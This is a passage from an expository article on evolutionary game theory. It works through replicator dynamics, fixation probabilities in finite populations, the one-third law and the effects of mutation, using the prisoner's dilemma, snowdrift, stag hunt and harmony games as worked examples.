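| Harmony (u = −1, v = 1) | x(1 − x) | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.090 |

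In one unit of time, an advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by e, or about 2.7.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators decline in any mixed population until only defectors remain. The share of cooperators takes about 2.5 units of time to fall from 99% to 50%, and about 4.1 to fall from 50% to 1%. The second decline is slower because the advantage of defecting falls from close to 2 when nearly everyone cooperates to close to 1 when nearly everyone defects.

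In the harmony game, cooperators increase at every mixture until they make up the whole population. Their payoff advantage is always 1 in this example, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows by the same factor each unit of time. Cooperators go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 9.2 units. Hauert connects this case with what biologists call by-product mutualism, in which helping others is a side effect of doing what is best for oneself.

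In the snowdrift game, the population settles at a cooperator share of x* = 1/3. The share rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above. The slope at the equilibrium is −2/3, so a small deviation halves about once per unit of time.

In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium is x* = 3/4, with a slope of +3/4. It separates two basins of attraction, each a set of starting mixtures that lead to the same end state. The population evolves to all stag hunters if more than three quarters hunt stags at the start, and to all rabbit hunters if fewer do. A starting share of 76% stag hunters rises above 99% after about 7.3 units of time, while a share of 74% falls below 1% after about 5.8.

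### Signs and magnitudes

The signs determine which of these outcomes to expect, and the magnitudes determine the position of x* and how fast the population changes. The position of x* depends only on the ratio of u to v, so multiplying all payoffs by ten does not move it. The population follows the same path ten times as fast.

Changing one payoff can move x* a long way without changing the sign of u or v. If rabbits are worth 1 instead of 3, the stag hunt has rows (4, 0) and (1, 1), so u = −3 and v = −1, and x* falls from three quarters to one quarter. Both versions are bistable, but three quarters of the possible starting shares now lead to everyone hunting stag, up from one quarter.

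In the hawk-dove game, if the prize adds V to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts C, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C and the rest are doves. If C is four times V, a quarter of the population will be hawks.

The magnitudes also show how close a game is to the next type. When an open road is worth b = 4 to each driver in the snowdrift model, the equilibrium share of cooperators is 2/3 if clearing it costs c = 2, 2/5 if it costs 3, and about 5% if it costs 3.9. The share falls gradually to zero at c = 4, beyond which v has the opposite sign and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

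Two signs are enough only because individuals meet in random pairs, which makes the cooperators' advantage change linearly with x. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that interactions in larger groups can produce a curve, which can cross zero several times. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) analyses one nonlinear model in which the signs at the two ends determine only whether the number of mixed rest points is odd or even. With the signs of a prisoner's dilemma, the model has either no mixed rest points or two, both below x = 1/2. When there are two, the lower one is unstable and the upper one is stable, so cooperators die out if they start below the lower one and otherwise survive as a minority.

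### Why selection need not raise the average payoff

The population often ends up at a mixture that pays less than it could get:

| Game | Average payoff at mixture x | At the end state | At the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 + 3x − x² | 1 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 6x − 3x² | 5/3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 3 − 3x + 4x² | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Harmony | 1 + 3x | 4 | 4 |

In all four examples, the average payoff is highest when everyone cooperates. The snowdrift population settles at an average of 5/3 (about 1.67), although everyone would get 3 if they all cooperated. The average falls to this level from 2.97 if the population starts with 90% cooperators, and rises to it from 0.57 if it starts with 10%. In the stag hunt, a population that starts with just under three quarters stag hunters averages about 3 at first, drops to 2.44, and then climbs back to 3 when only rabbit hunters remain.

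The reason is that a strategy spreads according to what it pays those who use it, regardless of what it does to their opponents. Suppose one individual switches from defecting to cooperating. Its own average payoff changes by F − G, and the average payoff of the individuals it meets changes by

x(R − S) + (1 − x)(T − P).

In the snowdrift game at x = 1/3, an individual who switches to cooperation gains nothing, but its opponents gain (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 5 = 4. Selection depends only on the individual's own gain, so the population stays at one third cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma at x = 1/2, switching to cooperation lowers the individual's payoff by 1.5 and raises its opponents' payoff by 3.5. Selection therefore favors defection, even though each additional defector lowers the total payoff.

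In a game with the signs of snowdrift, the population does better at x* than with universal cooperation if S exceeds R, because cooperators earn the same as everyone else at x* and their payoff is an average of R and S. In the Leader game with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1), half the population cooperates at equilibrium and the average payoff is 2.5, compared with 2 if everyone cooperates. The signs of harmony do not guarantee the best result. In the route-choice game, selection leads to everyone on the freeway with a payoff of 0, while a population with three quarters on the freeway would average 25.

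Average fitness can fall in a game because each type's fitness can change as the population evolves. If each type's fitness is constant, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the population's genetic variance in fitness, which is never negative. This is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a well-known result in genetics. Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, show that when fitness depends on a game, the average changes at a rate equal to the variance plus the average rate of change in each type's own fitness. The second term is zero when each type's fitness is constant, but in a game it can be negative and larger in size than the variance. In the prisoner's dilemma at x = 1/2, the variance contributes about +0.56, but everyone meets more and more defectors, which lowers the types'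 own payoffs at an average rate of about 1.31. The population average therefore falls at a rate of 0.75.

*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives an example from the geneticist Motoo Kimura in which two gene variants suit different environments and each variant's fitness declines as it becomes more common. There too, the population generally does not evolve towards maximum fitness.

There is still a quantity that selection always increases in a two-strategy game. It is the accumulated advantage of cooperating, obtained by adding up F − G over all mixtures from 0 to x:

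vx − (u + v)x²/2.

Under the replicator equation, this quantity rises at a rate of x(1 − x)(F − G)², which is the variance in payoff. For the snowdrift example it is x − 1.5x², which peaks at x = 1/3. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that such a function, called a potential, always exists with two strategies but not always with more. It corresponds to the average payoff only in special cases, such as S = T, where both players always get the same payoff. The potential is then half the average payoff plus a constant, so selection raises the average.

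### Other ways for strategies to spread

The replicator equation assumes that growth is proportional to payoff differences, but the end states of a two-strategy game can be predicted from a much weaker assumption. It is enough that the share of cooperators, x, changes continuously according to some rule dx/dt = g(x), and that the strategy with the higher payoff always grows. Then g is positive wherever cooperation has the higher payoff and negative wherever defection does.

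In a prisoner's dilemma that starts with both cooperators and defectors, the share x of cooperators falls continually but cannot go below 0, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were strictly between 0 and 1, g would have to be zero there, because otherwise x would keep moving at a speed that does not approach zero. But g is negative at every such point, so the limit is 0. The same argument applies to the intervals on either side of x* in the other games. Every rule of this kind produces the same end states and basins as the replicator equation, and only the speed differs.

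Hofbauer and Sigmund describe several such rules. If individuals compare payoffs with a randomly chosen other and copy them if their payoff is higher, with a probability proportional to the difference, x follows the replicator equation, up to a constant factor in speed. If individuals always copy anyone with a higher payoff, x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) in favor of the strategy with the higher payoff, however small its advantage. The direction of change then flips abruptly at x*, where the other strategy becomes the better one, but the end states are the same as under the replicator equation.

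Under the best response rule, a small fraction of the population at each moment switches to the strategy with the higher payoff against the current mixture. The share of cooperators, x, then changes at a rate of 1 − x when cooperating has the higher payoff and −x when defecting does. Starting from 90% cooperators, the snowdrift population reaches one third after about one unit of time and stays there, whereas under the replicator equation it approaches one third but never reaches it. The best response rule also allows an unused strategy to appear. In a prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperators would start to defect at once, without needing a first defector to copy.

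The condition that the better-paid strategy always grows does matter. It fails if individuals often choose the worse strategy by mistake. One common model of this is the logit rule, under which an individual who reconsiders cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^((G − F)/ε)),

where ε measures how prone it is to error. With ε = 1, the prisoner's dilemma example settles at about 23% cooperators. If the population starts with 10%, cooperators increase despite earning less, because more defectors switch by mistake than cooperators switch for a better payoff. As ε approaches zero, the logit rule approaches best response and the cooperators disappear.

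### Discrete generations

When a population reproduces in separate generations, the share playing each strategy changes in jumps and could overshoot the equilibrium. Whether it does depends on how strategies spread.

For ordinary reproduction, each type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its growth factor and divided by the average growth factor. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, study games in which u and v are both positive, with matching strategies paying zero. They prove that the reproduction model converges to x* from any mixture, however long the time δ between generations. A larger share of cooperators in one generation always means a larger share in the next, so a population that starts above x* stays above it. Near the equilibrium, each generation multiplies a deviation by

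1/(1 + δuv/(u + v)),

which is always between 0 and 1. For the reduced snowdrift matrix with δ = 1, the factor is 0.6.

Imitation can behave differently. If individuals revise their strategies at intervals of δ and copy better-paid others with a probability proportional to the gain, the new share is

x + δx(1 − x)[(1 − x)v − xu].

The update does not divide by an average growth factor, which would damp the change. Each step multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by 1 − δuv/(u + v). If this factor is between −1 and 0, the population overshoots but still converges. If it is below −1, the equilibrium is unstable. In the Leader game above, u = v = 2, so the equilibrium at one half becomes unstable when δ exceeds 2. With δ = 2.5, the population can alternate indefinitely between about 28% and 72% cooperators.

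Larger steps can lead to chaos. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos call the dynamics chaotic only if there is an uncountable set of starting mixtures such that populations started from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. Under imitation, they prove that large enough steps cause chaos when x* is between about 0.44 and 0.56. If x* is below 1/3 or above 2/3, the population converges for every step size that keeps the shares between 0 and 1. It also converges in the snowdrift example, where x* is exactly 1/3.

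Another learning rule, exponential weights, makes each strategy's share proportional to an exponential function of its accumulated payoff. Under this rule, the snowdrift example becomes unstable once δ exceeds 3. It becomes chaotic at some larger δ because u and v differ; if they are equal, the population eventually alternates between two mixtures instead. So the same game can be stable or chaotic depending on the rule, although all three rules become the replicator equation as δ approaches zero.

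Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, simulated the imitation formula with δ = 1, R = 1 and P = 0. For T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, the range that most studies cover, they found the same end states as in continuous time. In the snowdrift part of this range, u and v are at most 1, so uv/(u + v) is at most 1/2, far below 2, where the equilibrium becomes unstable. Cycles and chaos appeared at larger payoffs. *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games* (2021) gives two examples of games with chaotic solutions, Leader and Battle of the Sexes, which both lie outside the usual range. In *Amplitude death in coupled replicator map lattice* (2021), the mixed equilibrium of a Leader game is unstable under this kind of discrete-time map, while a prisoner's dilemma still reaches a fixed point.

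Vilone and colleagues suggest that these results may be relevant to bacteria, animals and humans. The case seems stronger for learned behaviour than for inherited strategies, because the reproduction model converges at any step size. Even for learning, payoffs have to be large enough that much of the population changes strategy in a single step.

### Fixed types and individuals who randomise

A cooperation rate of one third in the snowdrift game can mean that a third of the individuals always cooperate, or that every individual cooperates one time in three. An observer would have to follow the same individuals through several encounters to tell the two populations apart. Taylor and Jonker use the same mathematics for both, but the two populations can evolve differently when they are not at equilibrium.

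Suppose there are two types, one cooperating with probability p and the other with probability q, and let m be the average probability in the population. The first type's payoff exceeds the second's by

(p − q)[(1 − m)v − mu].

The more cooperative type therefore spreads whenever cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting at the current average probability of cooperating, m. Under the replicator equation, m changes at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of cooperating times the variance of the individuals' probabilities. With fixed types, p = 1 and q = 0, so the variance is x(1 − x), as before.

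Change is slower when individuals are more alike. In a snowdrift population with equal numbers of pure cooperators and pure defectors, m is 1/2 and falls at a rate of 0.125. If half the individuals instead cooperate with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, m is still 1/2 but falls at a rate of only 0.005. It also stops falling before it reaches one third, because the less cooperative type takes over and m stays at 0.4 until a type that cooperates less often appears. For m to reach one third, the population must include either types that cooperate with probabilities above and below one third or a type that cooperates with exactly that probability.

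Once the average is one third, all types get the same payoff, so selection does not favour a mixture of fixed types, a population of identical randomisers, or any other combination with the same average over the others.

The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is unstable in either kind of population. The snowdrift mixture resists invasion because it does better against any rival strategy than the rival does against itself. If the rival cooperates with probability q, this difference is (u + v)(x* − q)², which equals −4(3/4 − q)² in the stag hunt. If everyone hunts stags with probability 3/4, a rare type with any other probability does as well against the residents as they do against each other, and better against its own kind than they do against it, so it can invade.

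Sexual reproduction makes the outcome harder to predict because offspring may not have the same strategy as either parent. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in a two-strategy game with a stable mixed equilibrium, the population's average strategy still converges to x* if some mixture of the available gene variants can produce that average. For example, if every genotype in a snowdrift population cooperates at least half the time, the average cannot reach an x* of one third.

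## Predicting the outcome in a finite population

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a population of 50, a strategy with the higher payoff can still disappear because the few individuals using it happen to die early. Finite size also changes the payoffs, because no individual plays against itself. In a small enough population, this change can reverse the sign of a strategy's advantage.

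### The Moran process

The usual model comes from population genetics and is known as the Moran process. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, adapted it to games. The population always has N individuals, of whom i cooperate. Each step works as follows:

1. Everyone plays everyone else. A cooperator meets i − 1 other cooperators and N − i defectors, so its average payoff is F = [(i − 1)R + (N − i)S]/(N − 1). A defector meets i cooperators and N − i − 1 other defectors, so it averages G = [iT + (N − i − 1)P]/(N − 1).
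2. One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance is proportional to its fitness, which is 1 − w + w × payoff. The number w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the game matters. At w = 0 everyone has the same chance, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff.
3. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces a random member of the population, possibly the parent.

In the snowdrift game with rows (3, 1) and (5, 0), one cooperator among four defectors earns 1, and each defector earns 5/4. With w = 1/2, fitness is (1 + payoff)/2, so the cooperator's fitness is 1 and each defector's is 9/8. The cooperator reproduces with probability 2/11, and its offspring replaces a defector with probability 4/5, so the number of cooperators rises to two with probability 8/55. It falls to zero with probability 9/55 and stays at one with probability 38/55.

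Without mutation, a lost strategy never returns. Chance can eliminate either strategy from any mixture, so one of them eventually takes over the whole population, which biologists call fixation. A prediction for a finite population therefore gives the probability that each strategy reaches fixation and how long that takes.

### The chance that a single mutant takes over

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) derives the probability φ(i) that cooperators eventually take over when there are i of them. In each step, i changes by at most one. Let γ(i) be the probability that i falls divided by the probability that it rises. Both probabilities contain the factor i(N − i), which cancels, so γ(i) is a defector's fitness divided by a cooperator's.

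The chance of success from i must equal the average of the chances after the next step, weighted by the probabilities of getting there. Rearranging this condition gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i)[φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each additional cooperator thus raises the chance of success by γ(i) times as much as the one before. Since φ(0) = 0, the first increase is φ(1), the second is γ(1)φ(1), the third is γ(1)γ(2)φ(1), and so on. All N increases must add up to φ(N) = 1, so a single cooperator takes over with probability

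φ(1) = 1/[1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)].

If both strategies always have the same fitness, every γ is 1, the denominator has N terms equal to 1, and φ(1) = 1/N. This also follows without algebra, because the whole population will eventually descend from one of its present members, and without selection each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Selection is said to favor a mutant if its fixation probability is above 1/N, and to oppose it if it is below 1/N.

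The fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators is the last product in the denominator divided by the whole denominator. In the snowdrift example with five individuals, the products are about 1.13, 1.58, 2.49 and 4.28. A single cooperator takes over with probability 9.6% and a single defector with probability 41%, compared with 20% for a neutral mutant.

Even a mutant with a clear advantage often fails. Antal and Scheuring find in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that, for large N and w = 1, a lone cooperator in a harmony game takes over with probability 1 − P/S. In the game with rows (4, 2) and (3, 1), this probability is one half. By the same reasoning, a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3 and T = 5 succeeds with probability 1 − R/T, or 40%. The replicator equation correctly predicts that defectors spread once there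 are enough of them, but 60% of lone defectors leave no lasting descendants. Starting with more mutants quickly reduces this risk. Ten cooperators in the same harmony game would fail less than once in a thousand times.

### How small size can reverse a sign

A lone cooperator gets S from every opponent. Each defector gets T from the cooperator, who is one of its N − 1 opponents, and P from the others. The cooperator's advantage is therefore

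v − (T − P)/(N − 1).

Similarly, the advantage of a lone defector among cooperators is

u + (R − S)/(N − 1).

As N grows, the corrections vanish and the signs of u and v decide, as before. In a small population the corrections can be larger than u or v. For the four example games they give:

| Game | Lone cooperator's advantage | Lone defector's advantage | Both signs match v and u from |
|---|---|---|---|
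| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 − 4/(N − 1) | 2 + 3/(N − 1) | N = 2 |
| Snowdrift | 1 − 5/(N − 1) | 2 + 2/(N − 1) | N = 7 |
| Stag hunt | −3 | −1 + 4/(N − 1) | N = 6 |
| Harmony | 1 − 2/(N − 1) | −1 + 2/(N − 1) | N = 4 |

In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors in a population of five or fewer and the same in a population of six. The payoff difference changes linearly with the number of cooperators, so in a population of five or fewer, defectors do better at every mixture and the game works like a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt also works like a prisoner's dilemma in populations of four or fewer, as does the harmony game in a population of two. With three individuals, the two strategies in the harmony game earn the same at every mixture.

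The reversal can happen in larger populations if the game is close to a boundary between types. When an open road is worth 4 and clearing it costs 3.9, v is 0.1, and a lone cooperator has an advantage only if N is at least 42.

For any number of cooperators i, the advantage of cooperating is

[(N − i)v − iu − (R − P)]/(N − 1).

The sign of R − P did not affect evolution in a large population, but it does in a finite one. Taylor and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the game itself, in which u becomes u + (R − P)/N and v becomes v − (R − P)/N. If R is greater than P, shrinking the population moves any game towards the signs of a prisoner's dilemma. In a deadlock, where P is greater than R, the shift is reversed and weakens the advantage of defecting. A prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock with the same u and v therefore no longer evolve identically.

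In a finite population, adding a constant to a column can also change the outcome. Taylor and colleagues give an extreme example in which both rows are (3, 1), so everyone gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector. Both u and v are zero, so neither strategy has an advantage in a large population. But individuals don't interact with themselves, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. With w = 1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/(2N) and a lone defector with probability 3/(2N). The ratio between these probabilities is the same for every N because the payoff difference shrinks as the population grows but acts over more steps.

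In a population of one cooperator and one defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T, so only these two payoffs matter. Taylor and colleagues call the strategy with the higher payoff here "spiteful", because in a small population an individual can gain by reducing its competitors' payoffs. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) calls a strategy insuperable if no opponent can get more than the player using it. Defecting is insuperable whenever T is at least S. In the hawk-dove game, a hawk always gets at least as much as its opponent, however severe the injury, so Chalub and Souza expect small populations to select for violence. They acknowledge that evidence on aggression and population size is scarce, and that members of small populations are often close relatives, which tends to reduce aggression.

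### The one-third law

The formula for the fixation probability becomes much simpler under weak selection, when w is so small that the game barely affects reproduction. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used the simpler formula to find a rule for games in which both uniform populations are stable. In a large population, selection favors a single mutant if the unstable mixture x* contains less than one third of the mutant's type.

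When w is small, γ(i) is approximately 1 − w(F − G), so each product in the denominator is approximately 1 minus w times a sum of payoff advantages. The advantage at a given i appears in the N − i products from the i-th onwards. A single cooperator's chance therefore exceeds 1/N if the advantages of cooperating, each multiplied by N − i, have a positive sum.

For large N, the cooperators' advantage is (1 − x)v − xu and its weight is proportional to 1 − x. Adding up over all shares x from 0 to 1 gives

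v/3 − u/6 > 0, or 2v > u.

Dividing by three gives (2/3)v − (1/3)u > 0, which means that cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting when one third of the population cooperates. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) states the law in this form. The weights put the threshold below one half because a lone mutant's descendants must pass through mixtures in which they are rare before they can benefit from being common. Traulsen and Hauert add that, on average during an invasion, one third of the mutant type's encounters are with its own kind.

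In the stag hunt with rows (4, 0) and (3, 3), x* is 3/4. This is above one third, so selection opposes a single stag hunter taking over a population of rabbit hunters. The unstable mixture contains only one quarter rabbit hunters, so selection favors a single rabbit hunter taking over a population of stag hunters. In a large population, that rabbit hunter gets 3 at first while the others get nearly 4. Its descendants tend to decline while they make up less than a quarter of the population, but if they pass that point by luck, their advantage from there on more than makes up for the early disadvantage.

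If rabbits are worth only 1, x* falls to 1/4, and by the law selection favors a single stag hunter instead. When x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, selection opposes a single mutant of either type.

The effects are small, as expected under weak selection. With N = 100, a neutral mutant has a 1% chance of taking over the population. In the original stag hunt with w = 0.001, the chance is about 0.92% for a stag hunter and 1.02% for a rabbit hunter.

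For a population of any size, the exact condition under weak selection is

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

The condition reduces to S > T at N = 2 and becomes the one-third law for large N. With rabbits worth 1, it holds only when N is at least 6.

Nowak and colleagues asked how cooperation could start in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, does well against itself but loses the first round against a player who always defects. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and an average of n rounds, the game between these two strategies is a stag hunt if n exceeds 2, and x* is 1/(2n − 3). In a large population, selection favors a single tit-for-tat player if n exceeds 3. In a population of four, n must exceed 6.75, and in a population of three, 10.5. Under the replicator equation, such a player would fail for any number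 of rounds because it starts below x*.

The one-third law assumes a large population and weak selection, but for any fixed w above zero, it fails once the population is large enough. Traulsen and Hauert point out that the law holds when N times w is much less than 1. When the product is much greater than 1, the population behaves as the replicator equation predicts, and a strategy with a disadvantage when rare has almost no chance of taking over. Taylor and colleagues give an example with payoff rows (2.9, 1.8) and (2.2, 2), where x* is 2/9. With w = 1, selection favors a single cooperator when N is between 10 and 76, but opposes it in smaller and larger populations.

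The law doesn't depend much on the details of reproduction. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), it also applies to a model in which the whole population reproduces at once, and to a large class of other models from population genetics, although there are exceptions. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) extends the weak-selection calculation to more than two types.

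### Invasion and replacement

The single rabbit hunter shows that two questions with the same answer in a large population can have different answers in a finite one. One is whether a lone mutant earns more than the residents, which Taylor and colleagues call invasion. The other is whether its fixation probability exceeds 1/N, which they call replacement. Asking both questions about both strategies gives sixteen combinations of answers, of which eight are possible:

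| Lone cooperator earns more than residents | Lone defector earns more than residents | Selection can favor replacement by |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cooperators only |
| No | Yes | Defectors only |
| Yes | Yes | Both, cooperators only, or defectors only |
| No | No | Neither, cooperators only, or defectors only |

The last row excludes the case in which selection favors replacement in both directions. If neither mutant can invade, γ starts above 1 and ends below 1, so the products in the fixation formula rise from 1 to a peak and then fall. If a single cooperator's chance of fixation exceeds 1/N, the average of all N terms is below 1, so the last product must be the smallest term. A single defector's chance of fixation is that last product divided by the sum, so it must be below 1/N. Reversing the inequalities in this argument shows that if both mutants can invade, selection cannot oppose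 replacement in both directions.

The same matrix can fall under several scenarios in turn as the population grows. Taylor and colleagues analyze a game with rows (3.1, 1.02) and (3, 1) at w = 1. Its payoff differences have the signs of harmony, but both are small (u = −0.1 and v = 0.02).

| Population size | Lone cooperator earns more | Lone defector earns more | Selection favors replacement by |
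|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 | No | Yes | Defectors |
| 22 to 30 | No | No | Defectors |
| 31 to 50 | No | No | Neither |
| 51 to 101 | No | No | Cooperators |
| 102 or more | Yes | No | Cooperators |

A biologist who used the signs of u and v would predict harmony at every population size, which is fully correct only for populations of 102 or more. But Taylor and colleagues prove that selection favors cooperators at every population size in harmony games where S is greater than T.

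Nowak and colleagues use both criteria to redefine evolutionary stability. They call a strategy stable in a population of a given size only if selection opposes both invasion and replacement by a rival. By this standard, hunting stags in the example game is not evolutionarily stable under weak selection at any population size. In populations of six or more, a single rabbit hunter earns less than the stag hunters but still takes over more often than a neutral mutant would. Hunting rabbits meets both conditions.

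### How long coexistence lasts

In a snowdrift game, the replicator equation predicts a permanent mixture of the two strategies, but in a finite population one of them must eventually disappear. The two predictions are compatible because this can take so long that nobody would observe it.

To lose its cooperators, a snowdrift population has to move from x* to zero against selection. This takes a run of unlikely steps whose length grows in proportion to N. The probability of the whole run is roughly the product of the odds at each step, so it shrinks exponentially with N, and the expected waiting time grows exponentially. Until the cooperators are lost, the population fluctuates around the mixed equilibrium, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) describes.

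The odds at each step also determine how fast the expected duration of coexistence grows with population size. In the snowdrift example with w = 1/2, this duration doubles with roughly every eight additional individuals in a large population, and defectors are more likely to win eventually. With w = 1, it doubles with about every three, and cooperators are more likely to win. This is because defectors get almost nothing when cooperators are rare, so if payoff is all of fitness, the last few cooperators are very hard to eliminate. The signs of u and v are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to predict which strategy will remain.

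In the other games, one strategy wins much faster. Antal and Scheuring compare fixation times with that of a neutral mutant, which, if it takes over, needs N(N − 1) steps on average, or N − 1 generations of N steps each. They find that fixation in a large population is faster than this whenever at least one pure strategy is evolutionarily stable, and slower when only the mixture is stable. In a stag hunt, the time a successful mutant needs to take over grows roughly as N ln N steps, so increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 only about doubles the number of generations.

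They also prove that in any given game, a successful lone cooperator and a successful lone defector take the same average time to reach fixation, even though their chances of success can be very different.

Fixation probabilities are therefore of limited use for snowdrift games, although the weak-selection condition 2v > u still applies. Because u and v are positive here, the condition means that selection favors a single cooperator if x* is above one third. Traulsen and Hauert state in words that the threshold is two thirds, but their inequality gives one third. In the running example x* is exactly one third, and the correction for finite size makes a single cooperator slightly less likely to fix than a neutral mutant.

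Chalub and Souza illustrate the rule with a hawk-dove game in which the prize adds 3 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. The equilibrium share of hawks is 30%, just under one third, so selection opposes a single hawk in a large population. They calculated the fixation probability with payoffs that matter less as the population grows, and found that selection favors the hawk up to N = 13 and opposes it in larger populations.

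### When only a few encounters precede each birth

The Moran process described so far assumes that everyone has played everyone else before anyone reproduces. Roca and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their model, s random pairs play one after another, and each individual accumulates its payoffs. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its total, then reproduces. Its offspring replaces a random individual, and all totals return to zero. When s is very large, every individual's total is close to its expected value and the usual results apply, but when s is small, many individuals have not played at all before one reproduces.

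At s = 1, only one pair plays before each birth. If both play the same strategy, the parent is certain to play it too, however small the payoff R or P. If they play different strategies, the cooperator reproduces with probability S/(S + T). So R and P have no effect, and the strategy with the higher payoff against the other has the advantage. This is also true in a population of two, but at s = 1 it holds for any population size.

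Roca and colleagues calculated the outcome for three games:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Outcome at s = 1 | Outcome at large s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 | Defectors win from almost any start | Cooperators win |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Defectors win from almost any start | Depends on the start (x* ≈ 0.49) |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 | Defectors soon win | Long coexistence (x* ≈ 0.19) |

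The harmony result is the most surprising, because cooperating earns a higher payoff there against either opponent. A single defector in a large population of cooperators takes part in the one encounter with probability 2/N, always against a cooperator, and then reproduces three times out of four, so it gains a copy with probability about 1.5/N. It dies with probability about 1/N. Defectors are therefore one and a half times as likely to increase as to decrease. If there is one defector at the start, cooperators win about two thirds of the time. If there are ten, cooperators win less than 2% of the time, even if there are 990 of them.

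Roca and colleagues repeated the harmony and stag hunt calculations for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. In the harmony game, the advantage shifts from defectors to cooperators at s = 2 or 3, and by about s = 10 the outcome matches the replicator equation. The number of encounters needed is nearly the same for all three population sizes. In the stag hunt, lowering s moves the unstable mixture towards full cooperation until the cooperative basin disappears, and the outcome matches the replicator equation again only at about s = 100. The same changes occur in the smallest population, but chance makes them less sharp.

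In the snowdrift game, the time until one strategy takes over grows in proportion to N at s = 1. With more encounters between births, this time rises steeply towards a limit that grows exponentially with N. A population with too few encounters therefore loses the coexistence predicted from the signs of the payoffs.

To test whether these results arise only because individuals who haven't played cannot reproduce, Roca and colleagues gave everyone a baseline fitness. When the baseline was about as large as the contribution from the game, the pattern stayed the same. When it was ten times as large, evolution became almost neutral, but the remaining bias was in the same direction.

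The assumption that payoff totals return to zero after each birth may matter more. An individual in this model lives for N births on average, so even at s = 1 it plays about twice, but each payoff counts only towards the next birth. The model is therefore a better fit for individuals whose latest encounter decides whether they reproduce, or whether others copy them, than for animals that build up reserves over many encounters.

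## Finding where a population spends its time when strategies mutate

Fixation is permanent only if a lost strategy never comes back. Mutation can bring one back, because offspring sometimes differ from their parents, and people make mistakes or try something new. No finite population then stays uniform forever, so the prediction has to be a stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends at each mixture in the long run.

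### Mutation in the replicator equation

Mutation also changes the outcome in a very large population, where chance plays no part. Suppose individuals switch to the other strategy at rate μ, whatever the payoffs. Defectors then turn into cooperators at rate μ(1 − x) and cooperators into defectors at rate μx, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)v − xu] + μ(1 − 2x).

The new term is positive when cooperators are a minority and negative when they are a majority, so mutation always pushes the population towards an equal mixture. It isn't zero at x = 0 or x = 1, so the uniform populations are no longer rest points. For the four example games, the stable shares of cooperators are:

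| Game | No mutation | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| Snowdrift | 33.3% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| Harmony | 100% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Stag hunt | 0% or 100% | 0.3% or 99.0% | 3.4% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, when cooperators are rare, mutation adds them at a rate of about μ and selection removes them at a rate of about |v|x. These rates balance at x = μ/|v|, which is 1% in the first case.

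Mutation changes the stag hunt more than the other three games. As μ increases, the upper stable mixture falls and the unstable one rises from three quarters, until they meet at about 86% stag hunters when μ reaches 0.074. Above that rate neither exists, so a population that starts with only stag hunters ends up hunting mostly rabbits. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* likewise reports that mutation shifts the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma slightly but can qualitatively change that of a coordination game (another name for games with the signs of a stag hunt).

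A stag hunt keeps both of its stable mixtures only while mutation stays below a threshold that depends on the payoffs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation* (Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) uses a version with payoff rows (3, 0) and (2, 1), so u = v = −1 and the unstable mixture is at one half. The threshold for this game is μ = 1/4.

Mittal and colleagues distinguish mutation in adults from errors in reproduction. If a fraction m of all offspring have the strategy their parent doesn't use, the extra term is

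m[(1 − x)G − xF],

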